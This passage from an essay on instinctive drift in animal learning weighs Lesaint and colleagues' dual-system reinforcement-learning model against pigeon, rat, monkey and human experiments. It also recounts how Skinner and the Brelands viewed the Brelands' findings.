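The model also reproduced the result with a second, harmless key that the birds could peck without losing food. The planning system has no preference about which key to go to. But food always follows the harmless key, while it follows the first key only when the pigeon doesn't peck it, so the harmless key acquires more value and attracts the pecks. When the experimenters switched the two keys' roles without warning, both the real and the simulated pigeons soon switched too. Dayan and colleagues' earlier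 model could not easily do this, because it added the same bonus to any action that the modellers had labelled Pavlovian in advance.

In another of the Williamses' experiments, one light stayed on all the time and only changed position between trials. Pigeons pecked it if there was nothing else to peck, but they largely ignored it when another light came on just before food. To reproduce this result, Lesaint and colleagues assumed that an object loses value if it is present between trials, when no food comes. This assumption also keeps the feeder from becoming more attractive than the key.

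These successes would be more impressive if the researchers had fixed the model's settings beforehand. Instead, they tuned its eight parameters by hand until the simulated birds behaved roughly like the real ones, because the published data were not detailed enough for a more exact fit. But they used nearly the same settings throughout, changing only ω and some starting values.

The explanation for the conflicting experiments is also rather convenient. If half of all pigeons had a high ω, the chance that all 12 of Sanabria and colleagues' birds would have a low one is

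½¹² = 1/4,096.

So the two laboratories would need to have used pigeons from different populations. That could have happened, since rats from different suppliers, and even from different colonies of one supplier, differ in how many approach a signal instead of the food. Nobody had shown such differences in pigeons when Lesaint and colleagues were writing, and they accept that the different procedures may also have mattered.

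The model explains the persistence of drift better than its other features. It does not explain why the pigeon pecks the key instead of nudging it or standing on it, because the modellers included an action called "engage" without specifying its form. To simulate a pig, they would have to decide that engaging a coin means rooting it. The model also does not produce weeks of good work followed by a decline, and Lesaint and colleagues note that it cannot reproduce the delay before real pigeons begin to peck.

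Other species show why the inherited movement matters. In an omission experiment with four squirrel monkeys, only one kept pressing the key when pressing lost it food, and only in the early sessions. The monkeys still turned towards the key, and sometimes went up to it without touching it. Monkeys don't eat by pressing things, so a signal for food may attract them without making them press. Guinea pigs that had been approaching a signal for food switched to the feeder once touching the signal lost them food. Lesaint and colleagues can account for both results by adjusting the model's settings, but the monkeys' way of eating is an equally good and simpler explanation.

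### Rats that go to the lever and rats that go to the food

Lesaint and colleagues originally built the model to explain differences among rats. When a lever comes out of the wall shortly before food arrives, some rats gnaw the lever, which is called sign-tracking. Others go straight to the food cup and gnaw that. Both groups get the same food at the same time, and both clearly know that the lever predicts it.

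Shelly Flagel and her colleagues reported in 2011 that the dopamine response in sign-trackers moved from the food to the lever during training, as a reward prediction error should. It did not make this shift in the rats that went to the food cup. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors kept rats from learning to sign-track, but not from learning to go to the food cup.

These results are a problem for the idea that animals learn every prediction of reward through dopamine. In the model, only the system that gives values to objects uses a dopamine-like error, and the planning system can learn where food will arrive without that error. A rat's response to the lever therefore depends on dopamine if its ω is high, but not if it is low.

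If the assumption about objects that stay in view is right, longer waits between trials should turn more rats towards the lever, because the food cup is present but empty during the wait and so loses more of its value. In 2018 Lee and colleagues, who included Khamassi, tested this and found that longer waits did increase sign-tracking, along with dopamine release at the signal. This is better support for the model than its fit to the old pigeon data, because the prediction came before the experiment.

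Lesaint and colleagues also predicted that, for pigeons in the omission procedure, dopamine should rise when the key lights up. It should rise again, but by less, if the pigeon doesn't peck and food arrives, and fall if the pigeon pecks and the light goes out. Covering the feeder between trials should make the feeder more attractive and so reduce the pecks that cancel the food. A similar test could be run with pigs. Coins that came out only when the pigs could earn food should attract more rooting than coins that lay in the pen all day.

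The rat results also make it a little harder to argue that rooting is its own reward. A supporter could say that some rats enjoy gnawing levers and others enjoy gnawing food cups, but would then have to explain why a longer wait between meals changes which one a rat enjoys. In the model, this change follows from how often food has come when each object was present.

### Approach and withdrawal in people

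People can also find it easier to approach when they expect something good. Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011), in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, had 46 volunteers sort pictures of mushrooms on a computer for small sums of money. In one part, volunteers collected a mushroom by moving the cursor onto it and clicking. In the other, they had to act to get rid of it, which for about half of them meant moving the cursor away and clicking in an empty box. The right response was to act for some mushrooms and to do nothing for others.

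The volunteers then watched abstract patterns that came with gains or losses of up to one euro. They sorted the mushrooms again with these patterns in the background, although the patterns were unrelated to which response was right. A pattern that had come with gains still made people more likely to move towards a mushroom and less likely to move away from one. A pattern that had come with losses had the opposite effect.

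This is what one would expect if anticipating a reward directly promotes approach. If the good patterns had only made people more energetic, they would have increased withdrawal as well as approach. Huys and colleagues also found no difference in how fast the volunteers had initially learned to approach and to withdraw. They think the Pavlovian tendency works as a built-in assumption that good things are usually worth approaching, so an animal doesn't have to learn this from scratch.

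However, adults have spent years reaching for things they want, so the volunteers could have learned this tendency. The experiment is better evidence that the influence exists than that people inherit it.

Such an influence can also outlast the reason for it. For the last block of trials in their experiment, Rigoli and colleagues removed the electrodes and told the volunteers there would be no shocks. With a fast ball, volunteers still did slightly worse when they saw the colour that used to mean danger, at 37% correct against 40%. Among those who were less good at the task, the figures were 29% and 36%. Like the pigeons, these volunteers had no reason to respond to the signal, but they lost much less by doing so.

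### How Skinner and the Brelands saw it later

Many behaviourists took the Brelands' paper as an attack. The Brelands had called their failures "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory" and written that studies of animals' natural behaviour were now more useful to them than recent work from American learning laboratories. Marian Breland Bailey recalled in a 2001 interview, reproduced by CattleDog Publishing, that Skinner at first thought the Brelands were abandoning his approach. "But we made up with him," she said. Biologists and anthropologists were much more enthusiastic, because they had found the psychology of the time too mechanical.

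Marian Breland Bailey thought the critics had misread the paper, and that her first husband's outspokenness might not have helped. The Brelands had meant that psychologists needed to look at what other animals actually do, which she thought they had forgotten how to do. The paper supports her, since the Brelands wrote in it that they did not mean to disparage conditioning techniques, only to show weaknesses in the philosophy behind them. Their company also kept using those techniques, and over 47 years it trained more than 15,000 animals of 140 species.

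By the 1990s, Marian Breland Bailey thought the argument was largely over. *Misbehavior* (Bailey and Bailey, 1993), which she wrote with her second husband, the animal trainer Bob Bailey, criticises many earlier behaviourists for ignoring differences between species, but adds that most behaviourists now accept instinctive behaviour, perhaps under another name.

Changing the name can hide a disagreement, though. A behaviourist can accept that pigs inherit rooting and still maintain that its consequences determine how often a trained pig roots. The Brelands made the stronger claim that rooting could displace the trained act even when the consequences favoured the trained act. The omission experiments support this claim for some pigeons, but evidently not for all.

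### Exceptions or fundamental?

Watkins lists instinctive drift as an example of learning that is not based on reward, and asks whether such examples are exceptions or fundamental. If the Pavlovian explanation is right, drift does depend on reward, since a pig roots the coin only because food has followed it. But the pig has not learned from reward what to do with a thing that predicts food.

The idea that evolution supplies rewards and animals learn their behavior from them is much older than reinforcement learning algorithms. Herrnstein describes an early version that the psychologist Leonard Troland published in 1928. Troland proposed that animals inherit "beneceptors", which signal things that are good for them, and "nociceptors", which signal harmful things, and that they learn from these signals how to behave. Animals of one species, living in similar places, will therefore seem to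 have instincts, but Troland thought these were mostly learned. He made a prediction that bears on Watkins's question, which was that a radically different environment "would produce unrecognizably different results."

The pigs rooted recognisably even in a pen with wooden coins and a piggy bank, which is radically different from a wood. This is a problem for Troland's view, although the pigs may have learned to root before their training began. The chicks that Woodruff and Starr fed by hand are clearer evidence, because they aimed feeding and drinking movements at lit keys in very unnatural surroundings. Lehrman would still ask how these movements developed in the egg, but the chicks had not learned them from beneficial results.

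Drift that keeps an animal from its food is probably an exception. It seems to require a task in which an object comes to signal food and the animal's inherited way of handling such objects delays or prevents the meal. Trainers can often avoid this by changing the task, as the Brelands did when they put the cage back for their baseball chickens. Outside captivity, an animal that bites or digs at a sign of food usually gets the food sooner, so the learned and inherited tendencies seldom conflict. Lesaint and colleagues suspect that the two systems evolved to work together for this reason.

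The process behind drift looks much more common than drift itself. Pigeons peck at signals that grain is coming even when pecking has no effect, and rats gnaw levers they don't need to touch. When a hungry pigeon pecks a lit disc to earn grain, the inherited response and the rewarded one are the same movement, so its success doesn't show how much of the pecking it learned from the reward.
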